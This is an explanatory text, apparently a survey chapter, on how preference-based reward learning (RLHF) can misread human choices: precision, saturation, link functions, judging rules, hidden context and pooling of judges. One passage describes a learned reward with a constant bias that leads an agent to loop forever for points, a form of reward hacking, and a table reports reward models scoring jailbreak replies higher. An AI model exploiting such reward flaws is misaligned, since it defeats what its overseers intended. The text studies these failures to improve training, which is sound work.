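The same problem arises when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, such as comparisons and demonstrations, because people may be more precise with one than with another. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this in simulations and with human participants. The learned reward could be much worse when the learner overestimated people's precision, and it improved when the learner fit the precision to data for each kind of feedback.

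### Precision that varies within a prompt

Pairwise comparisons can reveal when precision varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Xing proves that a set of scores can fit the choice rates exactly only if this holds for every three responses.

Inconsistent cycles can produce a wrong ranking even when most judges prefer the better response in every pair. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer A to C, and 88 per cent prefer B to C, because the difference between B and C is easy to see. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks above A.

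Xing looked for inconsistent cycles in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between the answers of two language models. By a measure based on squared log-odds, 4.2 per cent of the pattern in the votes could not be reproduced by any set of scores. Sampling error alone would produce an average of 2.5 per cent. The excess is statistically significant but small. It may come from uneven attention, but Xing notes that pooling votes across people and prompts can also cause it.

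This test cannot detect differences in precision between prompts. A factor shared by all comparisons on one prompt multiplies their log-odds equally, so the cycles remain consistent.

### Nearly unanimous choices

As choice rates approach 100 per cent, large differences in reward produce only tiny differences in the data. The table shows roughly how many labels it takes to measure a reward gap with a standard error of 0.25 when λ = 1.

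| Gap | Choice rate | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 80 |
| 2 | 88% | 150 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1,600 |
| 7 | 99.9% | 18,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 350,000 |

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, attribute the pattern to the slope of the logistic curve. The error in the reward gap is approximately the error in the choice rate divided by this slope, which shrinks exponentially as the gap grows. At a gap of 7, an error of 0.1 percentage points in the choice rate produces an error of about 1.1 in the gap.

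Comparing good responses with a very bad one is therefore uninformative. Suppose two responses have rewards of 8 and 7. Against a response with a reward of 0, they win 99.97 and 99.91 per cent of the time. Compared directly, the better one wins 73 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues propose a training method that periodically replaces the comparison response with one from a newer version of the policy. They prove that the data this method needs grows only polynomially with the range of the rewards, whereas earlier bounds grew exponentially.

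Intermediate responses can also help measure a large gap. Measuring a gap of 10 as ten consecutive gaps of 1 takes about 8,000 labels in total for the same standard error as the direct comparison in the last row of the table. But suitable intermediate responses may not exist, and any error in the assumed form of the noise accumulates along the chain.

Saturation matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a learner assigns deleted data a utility of −40 instead of the true −90 from the earlier example. At a precision of 0.3, the programmer would almost always prefer a broken program to deleted data under either value. Even in 10,000 comparisons, the expected number of mistakes is about 0.06 with a utility of −40 and practically zero with −90. But the difference matters when choosing between the patch, which has a utility of 6, and the rewrite, which has a 69 per cent chance of success and a 2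 per cent chance of deleting data. The rewrite's expected utility is 5.1 with the true value and 6.1 with the learner's, so the learner wrongly chooses the rewrite.

### Responses that no comparison links

Scores are relative, so a learner can compare two responses only if a chain of comparisons connects them. *ℓ∞-Bounds of the MLE in the BTL Model under General Comparison Graphs* (2021) restates the classical result that the Bradley-Terry model determines all scores up to one common constant exactly when such a chain connects every two items. If the items form two unconnected groups, each group has its own constant.

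In ordinary preference data, each prompt is a separate group whose responses are compared only with each other. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of judges who compare poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with code. A reward model will still score both, but the comparisons provide no basis for saying that a particular poem is better than a particular program. The lack of a common zero point across prompts does no harm in KL-penalised training, but it does when a developer pools responses to different prompts.

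Comparing responses to different prompts could give their rewards a common zero, and also a common unit if judges make all these comparisons with the same precision. Suppose A and B answer one prompt and C answers another. Subtracting the log-odds of B over C from those of A over C gives λ[r(A) − r(B)], where λ is now the precision of the cross-prompt comparisons. The same method gives reward gaps on the other prompt in the same unit. However, judges may find it much harder to compare a poem with a program than to compare two poems.

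Weak links can also cause errors when data are finite. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) define a measure of connectivity that is low when two reward functions can nearly agree on all the training comparisons but differ greatly on the responses that matter. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four data sets and tested all the models on general instructions.

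| Training data | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Average learned gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0% |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2% |

The first two data sets focus on safety and have low connectivity to the test questions. SHP did better despite smaller gaps. UltraFeedback did best, but the test questions also came from it. Four data sets are also too few to separate the effect of connectivity from the effects of other kinds of similarity.

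### The wrong link function

The link function turns a reward gap into a choice probability. Bradley-Terry uses the logistic curve, but real choice errors may follow a different curve, which would distort the learned gaps.

Suppose instead that the programmer's errors follow the normal distribution, with gaps of 1 between "very fast" and "patched", 1.5 between "patched" and "broken", and 2.5 between "very fast" and "broken". The programmer then chooses the better program in these pairs 84.1, 93.3 and 99.4 per cent of the time. A learner that assumes the logistic curve converts these rates to gaps of 1.67, 2.64 and 5.08. If it uses only the two comparisons with the broken program, it calculates an indifference probability of 2.64/5.08 = 0.52 instead of the correct 0.6. It would then recommend a rewrite with a 55 per cent chance of success, although the patch is better.

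Occasional carelessness distorts the scale in the other direction. If a judge answers at random 10 per cent of the time, as in the model of Christiano and colleagues, the judge will pick the better option at most 95 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores this will never infer a gap above about 2.9, however large the true gap is.

In the example with the normal distribution, the learned gaps also fail to add up, since 1.67 + 2.64 is 4.31, not 5.08. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) shows that a learner can use additivity instead of a known link function. If judges prefer A to B as often as they prefer B to C, the two gaps must be equal whatever the link function. The rate at which they prefer A to C then gives the link function's value at twice that gap. With at least three responses per prompt and enough variety in the gaps, such comparisons determine the reward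 up to a single positive scale factor and a separate constant for each prompt.

The remaining scale doesn't matter if the developer fixes how far the policy may move from the starting model instead of fixing β. But Kallus assumes the same link function applies to every prompt. If the precision of the comparisons varies between prompts, reward gaps on different prompts still have no common unit.

### One label per pair

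Inferring a gap from a choice rate requires repeated judgments, but Khorasani and colleagues note that preference data sets often contain only one comparison per prompt. A single label gives a choice rate of 0 or 100 per cent. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that fitting such labels without restriction could push the gaps towards infinity, because a larger gap always makes the observed choice more probable.

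The reward model learns finite gaps between scores partly because a neural network tends to give similar scores to similar responses. In effect, it combines single labels from many prompts into a choice rate. Suppose 100 coding prompts each have one comparison between an answer with tests and an answer without them, and judges prefer the answer with tests 73 times. A network that treats the prompts as alike will learn a gap of about 1 for all of them.

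Judges may choose tests 73 per cent of the time on average even if the reward gap differs between prompts. For example, they might choose tests 50 per cent of the time on half of the prompts, where tests make no difference, and 96 per cent of the time on the other half. The true gaps would then be 0 and 3.2. The network can find these gaps only if it separates the two kinds of prompt. With one label per prompt, the data alone do not determine how to group the prompts, so the result depends on the network's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to learn some patterns rather than others.

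Evidence suggests that this generalisation recovers some cardinal information. Kaufmann and colleagues trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on artificial data with known utilities and found a clearly positive correlation between the true and learned sizes of the utility gaps in every setting they tried. However, they describe information learned this way as indirect and potentially unreliable.

Generalisation across prompts does not separate reward from noise either. If judges become less precise as questions get harder, a smooth network will learn smaller reward gaps for harder questions, even if the true gaps stay the same. Its reward gaps are comparable across similar prompts only if the judges' precision is also similar.

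## What if people do not judge by the assumed rule?

So far, the judge has chosen by the true reward, apart from random error. That assumption is natural for a finished program or a complete answer, but less so for part of a longer course of behaviour, such as the one-to-two-second clips that Christiano and colleagues showed their contractors. A clip may contain no reward and still be a good start. If a learner is wrong about how people take this into account, it will infer the wrong reward from their choices, however many it collects.

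### Four ways to score a clip

Let V*(s) be the best expected return available from state s, and Q*(s, a) the expected return from taking action a there and acting as well as possible afterwards. The advantage of the action is A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. (GRPO uses the same word for a response's normalised reward.) Without discounting, a person might score a clip in any of these ways:

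- Partial return: the sum of the rewards in the clip.
- Regret: the sum of V*(s) − Q*(s, a) over the clip's steps, which is the value that its decisions gave up. Lower is better.
- Change in expected return: the partial return, plus V* of the last state, minus V* of the first.
- Bootstrapped return: the partial return, plus the person's own estimate of the value that will follow the last state. This estimate may be wrong.

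Under each rule, the logistic formula turns the difference between two scores into a choice probability.

Suppose the programmer watches four clips of a coding agent's first hour of work on the slow program. In the first, the agent adds a stopgap that helps a little but rules out further improvement. In the second, it measures where the time goes, which is the best decision, but the result happens to be misleading. In the third, it guesses at the cause and happens to be right. In the fourth, it installs a library that the programmer wrongly believes will make the program very fast.

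| Clip | Reward in the clip | Expected return of the decision, Q* | True value of what follows | Programmer's estimate of what follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopgap | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unlucky measurement | 0 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Lucky guess | 0 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| New library | 0 | 1 | 1 | 12 |

Each rule favours a different clip. Partial return favours the stopgap, the only clip with any reward. Regret favours the measurement, because no other decision has a higher expected return. The change in expected return is highest for the lucky guess, at 0 + 10 − 8 = 2, and the bootstrapped return is highest for the library, at 0 + 12 = 12.

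The rules differ less in simpler settings. Without chance, regret is the negative of the change in expected return. If the programmer's estimates are also correct and both clips run from the same start to the end of the task, all four rules agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares whole courses of behaviour partly for this reason, although this makes it harder to tell which steps were responsible for the result. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues note in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that the differences also largely disappear when a language model gives a single response. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly for agents and long conversations.

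### Judging decisions

Partial return is simple because the judge needs no knowledge of the environment and the learner only has to add up rewards. But Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that it leaves out things people notice. If every step has a reward of −1, two steps towards a goal and two steps away from it have the same partial return, so the rule predicts that people will choose each equally often. It also ranks a clip of a car speeding towards a wall above a clip of a car that avoids a crash but gets scraped, as long as the first clip ends before the impact.

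They propose regret instead, and prove that unlimited comparisons by this rule determine the best policies:

1. A clip's regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in the clip is a best action.
2. If people compare all possible clips of a given length, the clips that no other clip beats are therefore those with zero regret.
3. Together these clips contain every best action in every state, so they determine the set of best policies.
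4. Any reward function that fits the data must put the same clips at the top, so it has the same best policies.

The proof works even if choices are noiseless. Suppose a gamble wins or loses at even odds, a loss is worth −10 and declining is worth 0. The gamble is worth taking if a win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. A perfectly reliable judge of outcomes ranks winning above declining and declining above losing in both cases, whereas a perfectly reliable judge of decisions prefers the gamble at 11, even in a clip where it loses, and declining at 9. The judge of decisions is in effect comparing lotteries, so these choices contain cardinal information.

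Regret-based choices can also reveal the discount factor, which choices based on partial return cannot do when each clip has only one step. But the regret rule relies on the strong assumption that the judge can recognise the best decision. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a rule between partial return and regret that requires less knowledge of the environment than regret does, on the grounds that people can learn some of what they need from the clips.

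To test the rules on people, Knox and colleagues taught participants to drive a delivery van on a grid. Most moves cost 1 or 2 dollars, reaching the destination earned 50, and hitting a sheep cost 50. The researchers excluded people who had not understood the task, which left 50 participants and 1,812 comparisons between clips. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, equivalent to typical probabilities of 57, 54 and 50 per cent for the choices people made. Regret predicted the choices better than partial return but still left much unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, choices also correlated with how much each clip improved the van's position (a rank correlation of at least 0.3).

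The regret rule's advantage for learning was clearest with little data. When Knox and colleagues trained on about 180 or more human comparisons, both rules always led to policies at least 90 per cent of the way from random to optimal. With between 18 and 90 comparisons, the regret rule led to policies that good more often. The researchers also collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the partial-return learner's performance. Without that batch, that learner did worse than a random policy.

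This task involved no chance, so the results support the change in expected return just as well as they support regret. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the case for regret to language models that reason in steps. It argues that people judge an unfinished step by where it could lead and by what the model could have done instead.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

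If people judge by regret, it is surprising that RLHF has worked so well while assuming partial return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. Both rules add up one number per step, so a learner that assumes partial return will fit the advantage A* and treat it as a reward.

This mistake is harmless in the training environment if the advantage is exact. The advantage is the true reward averaged over successor states, with potential shaping by V*, so the ranking of policies stays the same there.

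A learned advantage has errors, however, and comparisons of equally long clips cannot reveal a constant added to every step. Suppose each step has a reward of −1. A step away from the goal then has an advantage of −2, and the step back has an advantage of 0. If the learned values are all 1.5 too high, the two steps together give the agent −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, and it gets the highest total by repeating them forever.

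Knox and colleagues tested this effect in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, with simulated judges who followed the regret rule. They compared agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 runs. In 73 of these, they had correctly predicted the better method from whether the best loop had a positive total and whether the task was worth finishing. Extending the clips with zero-reward steps after the end of each task brought the highest learned value in each state closer to zero, but did not completely remove the bias.

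They also reinterpret chatbot training. Developers usually train a chatbot on each reply as if the conversation ended there, which seems to ignore the reply's effect on later turns. If labelers' choices reflect regret, the score already includes that effect, and choosing the highest-scoring reply is correct. The standard method is then coherent, but whether labelers judge this way is an empirical question. A developer who adds up scores over several turns would again face the problem of the unknown constant.

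### Separating goals from beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that people often want an AI system's help precisely because they don't know the best decision. The programmer, for example, was mistaken about the library. A learner that assumes the programmer judges by regret, and knows how the library really performs, can explain the choice only by inferring that the programmer values installing the library. The agent may then treat installing it as a goal in itself.

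Bootstrapped return allows another explanation, that the programmer expects good results to follow. Longer clips can distinguish the two explanations. If a clip continues past the installation and shows that the program is still slow, the score includes only the rewards along the way and the programmer's estimate for the new last state, not the estimate for the freshly installed library.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences between lotteries over endless courses of behaviour. Second, the person's preference between two clips must match their preference between the same clips when each is followed by the future they imagine. The imagined future may be wrong, but the starting state must not affect its long-run pattern. Under these conditions, if a reward and an estimate together fit all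 comparisons of clips, that reward represents the person's true preferences.

In a simulation on a 5-by-5 grid, two judges wanted a robot to reach the same corner. One wrongly believed the robot could leave through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The learner recovered nearly the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Larger value estimates slowed learning, but comparing only clips that ended in the same state sped it up because the estimates then cancelled.

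The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions about whether unlimited data lead to a reward that matches the person's goals in the real environment.

| How the person chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| Regret, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regret, mistaken beliefs | No | No | No |
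| Bootstrapped return | Not always | Not always | Yes |

The safest assumption here is that people judge by bootstrapped return, because it becomes partial return when all the estimates are zero. This assumption still fails if people judge decisions by mistaken beliefs.

People can also be wrong about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short road along a cliff, which is the best route for a perfect driver but dangerous for a clumsy one. The paper replaces A* in the regret rule with the advantage under the policy the judge expects the agent to follow.

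In their simulation, an agent that acted at random half the time earned an average return of −7.4 when the judge knew this and −8.5 when the judge assumed perfect behaviour. For a perfect agent, the return fell from 7.9 to 3.5 when the judge expected it to act at random half the time. But accurate beliefs were not always best. With 10 per cent random actions, the return was 3.1 when the judge assumed perfect behaviour and 1.5 when the judge knew the true rate.

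Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a self-driving car behaving well, a video of it crashing, or no video. Everyone compared the same kind of clips, in pairs with one faster drive and one more cautious drive. People who had seen the crash preferred caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015, with 46 people per group). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. For two people picked at random, one from each group, the probability that the one who saw the crash is more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the probability that the other is. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video. The analysis used only the answers that participants gave with the highest confidence.

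### Leading people towards the rule

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to change how people judge rather than what the learner assumes. They taught participants the reward function of a delivery game like the one in the earlier study. They then showed some participants each clip's partial return or regret, taught others to calculate one of these scores, and gave others only a differently worded question. In the wording experiments, the control question was "Which path do you prefer?" The alternatives asked about "better immediate outcomes" for partial return and "better decision-making" for regret.

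| Change | Intended rule | People, changed/control | Effect on choices | Effect on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the score | Partial return | 39/42 | Closer to the rule, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Showing the score | Regret | 43/42 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10/10 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10/10 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10/10 | Closer, p < 0.01 | Better |
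| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10/10 | No clear change | Better |
| Wording | Partial return | 9/9 | Slightly closer, p < 0.05 | Better |
| Wording | Regret | 9/9 | Slightly closer, not significant | Better |
| Wording, game with chance | Change in expected return | 10/10 | Slightly closer, not significant | Better |
| Wording, game with chance | Regret | 10/10 | Mixed, not significant | Mixed |

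Training had a strong effect partly because it changed the task. The trained groups had to say which path scored highest on the measure they had learned to calculate, rather than simply report a preference. Showing people the score is impractical because it requires already knowing the true reward. Rewording the question is easy, but its effects were small. Asking which path people would "prefer to start with" was meant to move choices towards the change in expected return, but it significantly moved them towards regret.

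Training people to judge by partial return made their choices follow that rule more closely, but the reward learned from those choices was worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to information that partial-return preferences cannot reveal, such as a constant added to the reward at every step. Participants also agreed more with the regret rule, rating it 6.3 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.2 for partial return.

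The groups were small, and many people failed the comprehension checks. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 participants from the main training experiment and 33 of 60 from the first wording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 1 of 11 people from the regret group but 9 of 19 from each of the other two groups, so the groups may have differed in more than their training.

### Attention and habit

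Even when a judge sees a complete answer, and all four rules agree, the choice may depend on more than the reward. Xing adds a habit term η to the log-odds of choosing one response over another:

log-odds = η + λ · (true reward gap).

Here λ is the judge's precision, which Xing attributes to attention, and η covers habits such as picking the first answer or the more familiar format. Both can vary from pair to pair. If 73 per cent of judges choose answer A over answer B, the log-odds are 1, which fits all of these explanations:

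| True gap, A minus B | Attention λ | Habit η |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 |
| −2 | 0.5 | 2 |

In the last row, A is the worse answer. Xing proves that for any rewards and any levels of attention, some set of habits reproduces the choice rates exactly. Even without habits, if attention can vary freely, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority does will fit the choice rates.

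More data of the same kind do not help. Repeating a comparison measures the log-odds more precisely, but still gives one equation with three unknowns. Each new pair adds its own λ and η. A larger network or a prior belief about rewards may favour one explanation, but only by assumption, because all of them predict the data equally well.

The standard model fits real votes closely. On Xing's Chatbot Arena data, the best set of scores lost only 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, some of it from sampling error. But a close fit does not rule out habits in how people judge. If people give every answer in a familiar format the same bonus, their choices remain perfectly consistent, and the reward model learns the bonus as part of the reward.

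### Telling the accounts apart

Comparing two clips that have the same partial return but end in different positions would distinguish the rules. If people judge by partial return, they should choose each clip equally often. In the delivery study they did not, which is good evidence that partial return does not fully explain people's choices, at least in that game.

Testing whether people judge by regret or by the change in expected return requires clips in which the same decision leads to different outcomes by chance. People who judge by regret should be indifferent between a winning and a losing clip of the same gamble, while people who judge by the change in expected return should prefer the winning one. The experiment with chance did not show which rule people follow naturally. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and the question they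 are asked.

A test of beliefs would use the same clips but change what people know about the environment or the agent. Partial return predicts no effect, so the self-driving study counts against it too. Bootstrapped return and belief-based regret both predict an effect, but they differ when two clips start and end in the same states. In that case, expectations about the future cancel under bootstrapped return, while a mistaken belief about what an action usually leads to can still affect regret.

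Detecting the effects of attention and habit requires changing how people judge. If more time or better information turns an even split into a clear majority, the judges had probably been missing something. If the split stays even, the answers may be equally good. Swapping the order of two answers would reveal a habit of picking the first, but not a preference for a familiar format. Xing also suggests recording response times, which can provide information about the reward gap that the choice alone does not.

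If people can follow more than one rule on request, a developer can use more than one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions, since judgments of outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and judgments of decisions show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

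## What is lost when many people's judgments are pooled?

So far, the judges have shared one reward function, even when they were careless or mistaken about the facts. Real preference data come from many people who want different things. Developers usually pool these people's choices and fit a single score to each response, so fitting the score means resolving disagreements as well as averaging out mistakes.

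### Pooled scores follow the Borda rule

Suppose 60 per cent of judges rank three responses to a prompt in the order A, B, C, and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. If nobody makes mistakes, A beats B in 60 per cent of the pooled comparisons, A beats C in 60 per cent, and B always beats C. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C. B gets the highest score, although most judges prefer A to either alternative.

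The Borda rule produces the same order. Under this voting method, each voter ranks the options and gives more points to those ranked higher. For pooled comparisons, a response's Borda score is the rate at which people prefer it to a response drawn at random from the comparison data. If a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, the scores are 57 per cent for A, 63 for B and 30 for C.

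Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show that the two orders always agree if each response can have any score. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof:

1. Let P(y, z) be the share of judges who choose y over z. At the best fit, no small change in r(y) lowers the loss, so its derivative with respect to r(y) is zero. This gives: average of P(y, z) over z = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over z.
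2. The left side is the Borda score of y. The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over z.
3. The function f is the same for every response, and it rises with t. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The Borda score depends on how often people prefer a response, not how strongly. Suppose the larger group's utilities for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, and the smaller group's are 0, 2 and 1. The average utilities are 6, 1.4 and 0.4. A has the highest average, and a majority prefers it to both B and C, but a policy strongly optimized for the learned reward would give B.

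Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, except for some unusual distributions, a reward model learned from pooled judgments ranks responses by average utility if people's deviations from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every response. This condition is plausible for random misjudgments, but less so when a response affects one group far more than another.

Real reward models also can't set each response's score independently, because one network scores them all. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem showing that when rewards are linear in fixed features of the response, the fitted reward can rank one response below another even if every judge prefers the first. The Borda rule itself would always rank the first response higher.

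Judges may also have a reason to misreport their preferences. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, 15 voters rank four options, and z beats x by 52 points to 51. One voter who prefers x to z then moves x to the top of the ballot and z to the bottom, so x wins 52 to 51.

### Slight preferences and large stakes

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The others may need to know about it to afford college.

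Suppose 80 per cent of users get 1 more point of utility from a reply that leaves out the grant, and the other 20 per cent get 10 more points from a reply that mentions it. Each user chooses between the two replies by the Bradley-Terry formula with a precision of 1.

| | High-income users | Low-income users | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Utility gained by mentioning the grant | −1 | 10 | 1.2 on average |
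| Rate of choosing the reply without it | 73% | 0.005% | 58% |

Mentioning the grant is better on average, but the reward inferred from the pooled choice rate is 0.34 higher for the reply that omits it. If the starting model gives both replies equal probability and β = 0.1, the trained model leaves the grant out 97 per cent of the time.

Adding more users would not correct the error. The choice rate would be the same if every user preferred the reply without the grant by 0.34, and then leaving the grant out would be right. Raising the low-income users' stake from 10 to 100 would change the pooled rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point, because these users already choose the grant almost every time. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no learning method can always recover the order of average utilities from pooled comparisons. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) add in *Clone-Robust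 AI Alignment* that the learned rewards can be arbitrarily far from the average ones, even with only two judges and perfect knowledge of the pooled choice rates.

Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is anything that affects judgments but is not an input to the reward model. Judges' instructions can be hidden context too. In a public data set from the AI company Anthropic, some comparisons record which reply is more helpful and others record which is more harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful reply.

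| Training data | Harmful reply scores higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

They then trained models that give each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Ranking replies by the 1st percentile of this distribution reduced the jailbreak figure to 13.4 per cent in the better of two versions, which was 66.2 per cent accurate on helpfulness. This method detects and avoids disagreement, but it does not measure how much is at stake for each person, so it would not reliably find the reply with the highest average utility.

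### Comparing one person's utility with another's

The average of 1.2 in the grant example assumes that a point of utility is worth the same to both groups. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not justify this, because it determines each person's utilities only up to a positive affine transformation, which can differ from person to person. Multiplying the high-income users' utilities by 20 would not change their choices between lotteries, but leaving the grant out would then be better by 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 10 = 14 points on average.

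Adding a different constant to each person's utilities raises the average for every response equally, so it doesn't change their ranking. Only the units have to match across people. Knowing only the ratios of utility differences within each person is not enough. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still holds with this information. If there are more than two options and people's utilities are not comparable, no method can always rank the options while respecting unanimous preferences, ignoring irrelevant options and avoiding a dictator.

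One approach is to put every judge's utilities on a common scale by a fixed rule. Suppose one judge's utilities for four responses W, X, Y and Z are 10, 1, 0 and 0, and another's are 0, 10, 10 and 0. The table compares W with X under four such rules.

| What the rule makes equal for both judges | First judge's gap, W over X | Second judge's gap, X over W | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from worst to best | 0.90 | 1.00 | X |
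| Sum of utilities, with the worst at 0 | 0.82 | 0.50 | W |
| Standard deviation | 2.14 | 2.00 | W |
| Distance from mean to best | 1.24 | 2.00 | X |

The rules give different results, and neither judge's choices could show which rule is right. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* argues that equal variance, and so equal standard deviation, is the most plausible way to give everyone an equal say. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples* defines the rule in the last row, among others. The results can also depend on which responses are listed. If a fifth response were added, and the first judge gave it 0 and the second gave it −10, the first rule would halve the second judge's gap and favour W.

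Giving everyone "an equal say" is a value judgment. With only two responses, all four rules give everyone the same gap, so the majority wins. In the grant example, that would treat a minor annoyance and the loss of a college place as equally important. Using the distance from worst to best is appealing if welfare means getting what one wants, because a person's favourite outcome then satisfies them fully. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Daniel Hausman, notes that this view of welfare has trouble with expensive tastes and with preferences adapted to circumstances. Someone used to hardship may need very little to reach the top of their scale. Measuring welfare by resources or opportunities makes comparison easier, but it replaces people's own preferences with someone else's list of what matters.

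The problem remains if we assume that all judges are equally precise. The noise in each person's choices then sets the unit in which their preferences are measured, so a decisive person counts for more than a hesitant one with as much at stake.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

If people's utilities can be put on a common scale, one can measure the worst-case loss. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio, with unlimited data, of the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method can lose half of the achievable average utility. They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same precision λ.

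Their bounds use the quantity

D = λ / (4σ(λ) − 2),

which is 1.08 at λ = 1, 2.34 at λ = 4.6 and 5.0 at λ = 10. At a precision of 4.6, a person picks the worst possible response over the best 1 per cent of the time.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least D | At least D |
| Nash learning | D | D |
| RLHF and DPO | At most D²; at least about λ when λ is large | Can grow exponentially with λ |

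The first row holds when there are many responses. It arises because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, so many tiny preferences move the choice rates more than a few large ones with the same total. For example, at λ = 4.6, suppose 2.3 per cent of people have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for the rest, while everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. Every pairwise choice rate is then 50 per cent, so the special response cannot be identified from the data. Its average utility is 0.023, compared with 0.0098 for any other response, a ratio of 2.34. Higher precision makes the curve bend more, so the bound gets worse as judges become more reliable.

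### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning, introduced by Rémi Munos and colleagues, treats training as a game between two policies instead of fitting a reward. A policy wins when people prefer its response to the other's. The method looks for a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against any other allowed policy. If a majority prefers one response to each of the others, and the choice of policy is unrestricted, the policy it finds gives that response. In the first example it would choose A, whereas RLHF chooses B. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the policy gives each of the three some of the time.

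Gölz and colleagues prove its bound as follows:

1. For utilities between 0 and 1, a person's probability of choosing y over z is at most ½ + (λ/4) · u(y) − c · u(z), where c = σ(λ) − ½.
2. Let y come from the Nash policy and z from the policy with the highest average utility. Averaging over people and responses turns u(y) and u(z) into the two policies' average utilities, W(Nash) and W(best).
3. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so (λ/4) · W(Nash) − c · W(best) is at least 0. Hence W(best)/W(Nash) is at most λ/(4c), which equals D.

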